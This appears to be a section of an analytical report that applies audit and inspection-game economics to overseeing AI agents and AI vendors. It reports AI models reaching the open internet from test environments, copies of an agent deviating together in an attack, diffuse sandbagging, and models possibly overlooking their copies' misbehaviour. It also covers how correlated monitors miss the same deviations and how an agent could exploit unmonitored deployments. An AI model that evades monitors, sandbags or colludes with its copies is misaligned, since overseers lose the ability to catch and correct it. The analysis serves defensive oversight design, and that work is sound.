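The sharper monitor separates honest work from each deviation better than the blunter one. But it reacts to the two deviations in exactly opposite ways, so after either signal the principal is indifferent between restricting the agent and leaving it alone, and does no better than with no monitor. A developer that tests its monitors against one kind of misbehavior at a time could therefore choose the monitor that is worse for deciding which agents to restrict. The problem shrinks when there are many signals per agent, because a long run of either signal is evidence of a deviation.

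The best reply to the worry about hidden actions is that a developer can give the same model the same task a hundred times, changing one detail at a time, which no employer can do with a worker. If the model deviates on 2% of attempts, a hundred repetitions have an 87% chance of showing at least one deviation. Anthropic has used this method to investigate the July incidents, resampling its models while changing parts of the environment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside internal monitoring.

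Replay shows what a model tends to do. This is a good basis for retraining the model, but it can't establish what one agent did on one occasion. Replay works poorly when the original task involved live systems that have since changed, or when the model can tell the copy from the original. It also requires the model to be available. METR couldn't query the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

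Stored logs at least let a developer audit old work with new tools. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). If each evaluation had left a single transcript, a random 1% sample would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Random audits can deter common deviations and measure their frequency, but they are a poor way to find something this rare.

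### Copies that deviate together

Human workers differ in their temptations and scruples, but copies of one model may have the same ones and act together, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

This matters most for the plan of auditing flagged work first. That plan deterred all hundred agents only as long as few of them deviated, because auditors can't check every flag when many agents deviate at once. It matters less for the list of 40 strict streams, where each agent's best choice depends only on its own audit rate. In the inspection game without commitment, where one action in five was a violation, copies that choose separately commit about 20 violations every day. If they all follow one shared signal, they commit none on most days and a hundred on one day in five. The average is the same, but the shared signal is worse for a company that can recover from 20 violations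 in a day but not from a hundred.

Monitors can also fail together. Three independent monitors that each miss 20% of deviations jointly miss 0.8%, but three copies of one monitor might all miss the same 20%. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models and now rely on these monitors as the main oversight of internal agents. A model that has learned to deviate might also have learned to overlook the deviations of its copies. OpenAI has reviewed each transcript with several monitors, including older models, which should help as long as the older models don't overlook the same deviations.

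But correlation also makes each audit more informative. If all hundred copies deviate on the same day, one thorough audit reveals it, and the developer can stop or retrain all of them. If they deviate on only 2% of tasks, ten random audits a day have an 18% chance of finding at least one case on the first day and a 98% chance within 20 days.

A developer could go further and announce that it will revoke every copy's access after one confirmed deviation. If an agent counts a loss to any copy as its own, the loss rises from 3 to 300 and the threshold drops from 25% to about 0.3%. This is a fragile way to reduce auditing, because nobody knows whether models care about their copies in this way, and false alarms would be ruinous. If a tenth of audits of honest work raised a false alarm, ten audits a day would shut down all hundred agents on about 65% of days.

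### Actions that call for certain checks

The budget examples counted harm as $H$ per stream and minimized the average. The best plan left 60 of the 100 streams unaudited. That is defensible when the worst an unwatched agent can do is skip some tests. Suppose each of those 60 agents has a one in 10,000 chance per day of doing something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending out a model's weights. The chance of at least one such act within a year is 89%. If every irreversible action in all 100 streams first had to pass a check that stops 99% of the bad ones, the chance would be below 4%.

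Deterrence is the only reason to randomize such checks. Let $q$ be the chance that a given action is harmful even though audits discourage it, $C$ the harm, $d$ the chance that the check stops it and $k$ the cost of the check. Each check saves $qdC-k$ on average. This is either positive for all such actions or negative for all of them, so the developer should check all or none. If an action has a one in a million chance of causing a billion-dollar loss and the check works nine times in ten, it's worth spending up to $900 on the check. If the loss would be $10,000, it's worth spending less than a cent.

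The two kinds of checking can share a budget. If the hundred streams produce four requests a day for irreversible actions, the developer should use four of its ten audits to check those requests before the actions take effect. The other six can cover 24 streams at an audit rate of 25%. In practice, automated tools do much of this checking. Anthropic's classifier blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining sandboxes and blocking safeguards with monitoring.

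Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from blocking actions. It also has its own entry for "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks, with no single action bad enough to block. Random audits fit this threat better than checking every action does, as long as the auditors can recognize work that is worse than the model could have done.

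Listing the dangerous actions is the hard part. A developer can require a check before anyone exports model weights, but it may not foresee that a routine change to a configuration file will open a network to the internet. Anthropic's July incidents began with a misconfigured environment at an outside partner, which no list of the models' dangerous actions would have included. Unforeseen actions are covered only by whatever general monitoring exists, which is a reason to keep some blind audits in every stream even when concentrating them would deter more agents on average.

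### Whether developers can bind themselves

A developer that promises audits and then finds no violations will want to skip them. Automation weakens this temptation. In the inspection game, agents comply 80% of the time when the audit cost is 0.2, but 99% of the time, even without a promise, when a model can do the audit at a cost of 0.01. Software can also make the random draw and log the result, so that skipping an audit leaves a record. The commitment problem remains for expert audits, which take experts away from other work. In spring 2026, new training environments arrived at Anthropic faster than people could judge the ones that automated review had flagged. The company then froze all changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The freeze put checking ahead of speed, but management could have decided otherwise.

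Promises to outsiders have so far left developers a way out. Until it approved the release of its information, any company in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 could withdraw without the public learning of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's later review of its August risk report, although it redacted nothing. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will disclose misbehavior it has found. The framework is voluntary, and promising to report what audits find does not commit the company to carrying them out.

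Several groups have proposed stronger arrangements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how well they oversee their agents' actions, and says that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. monika_j and Hobbhahn suggest that such evaluators test specific claims, for example that monitors cover every internal deployment and would detect agents running without permission. GovAI wants companies to report their monitoring coverage for each type of deployment and the delay between an attack and its detection. An evaluator inside the company could also confirm that the random draws happened and that an audit followed each one.

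A developer should decide what to publish based on who will read it, including AI models, which learn from public text. Publishing an audit rate above the threshold supports deterrence, because an agent has to know the odds to respond to them. But an agent could use a published list of unmonitored deployments to choose where to misbehave. The developer could publish only the audit rates and give such details to evaluators in confidence.

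### AI services sold by other firms

Many companies buy work from a firm that runs AI agents instead of running their own. The agent in the contract model is then the vendor, which wants profit, bears costs and can turn down the contract. Its hidden action might be using a cheaper AI model, as in the earlier contracts for AI work, or how closely it monitors its own agents. Most of the assumptions that fail for a developer's own models hold for a vendor.

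Suppose a customer buys 1,000 jobs a month, and the vendor saves 1 per job by cutting corners. If an audit finds a problem, the vendor gives up the saving and pays a fine of 3. Of the jobs they check, audits catch 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flag 10% of the good ones. As calculated earlier for these error rates, the customer has to audit about 34% of jobs to deter corner-cutting, and an honest vendor expects to lose about 0.10 per job to false alarms. An honest vendor will want roughly 103 more a month to accept these terms, so the participation constraint matters again. On average, the customer recovers this extra payment by collecting about 103 a month in fines. The fines give the customer a reason to carry out the audits it promised, but also to find faults that aren't there, so the two sides may want an independent auditor.

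The gain from randomizing pay applies only partly to vendors. It depends on the vendor's dislike of risk, which is probably weak in a large company with thousands of customers and stronger in a start-up that relies on a single customer. A start-up also can't pay a fine larger than its assets, which rules out combining very rare audits with enormous penalties.

A vendor's reputation can partly substitute for a fine. If the vendor lost ten contracts like this one after a single confirmed violation, its loss would be 30 instead of 3, and with perfect audits the threshold would fall from 25% to about 3%. For this to work, customers would have to share their findings, and each would prefer that the others pay for the audits.

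Lotteries over audit regimes are also easier to use with firms than with AI models. Each quarter, a large customer with a hundred vendors could tell 40 of them that it will audit 25% of their work. A vendor's managers can calculate what such a notice means for them, whereas an AI developer still has to find out whether its models respond to a stated audit rate at all. Vendors could wait to take shortcuts until a quarter when they receive no notice, so the scheme suits work that they can't postpone.

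Some outside evaluators test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic can't directly see how carefully they seal their test environments. One partner had built all four of the evaluations in which models reached the open internet. Anthropic has since asked every outside evaluator to commit to practices that include cutting off internet access by default, verifying the configuration before each evaluation and monitoring the model in real time. The published practices don't mention random inspections or fines. Anthropic decides who gets early access to its models, which these firms need, and it could make that access depend on inspections at random times.

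The customer has fewer technical tools than a developer. It usually can't set the model's training reward, replay the work with the same model or read the logs of every action, so it has to write what it needs into the contract. The contract binds the vendor but not its AI agents. A fine gives the vendor a reason to spend money on monitoring, but if the vendor can't detect how its agents misbehave, it pays the fine and still can't prevent the next violation.
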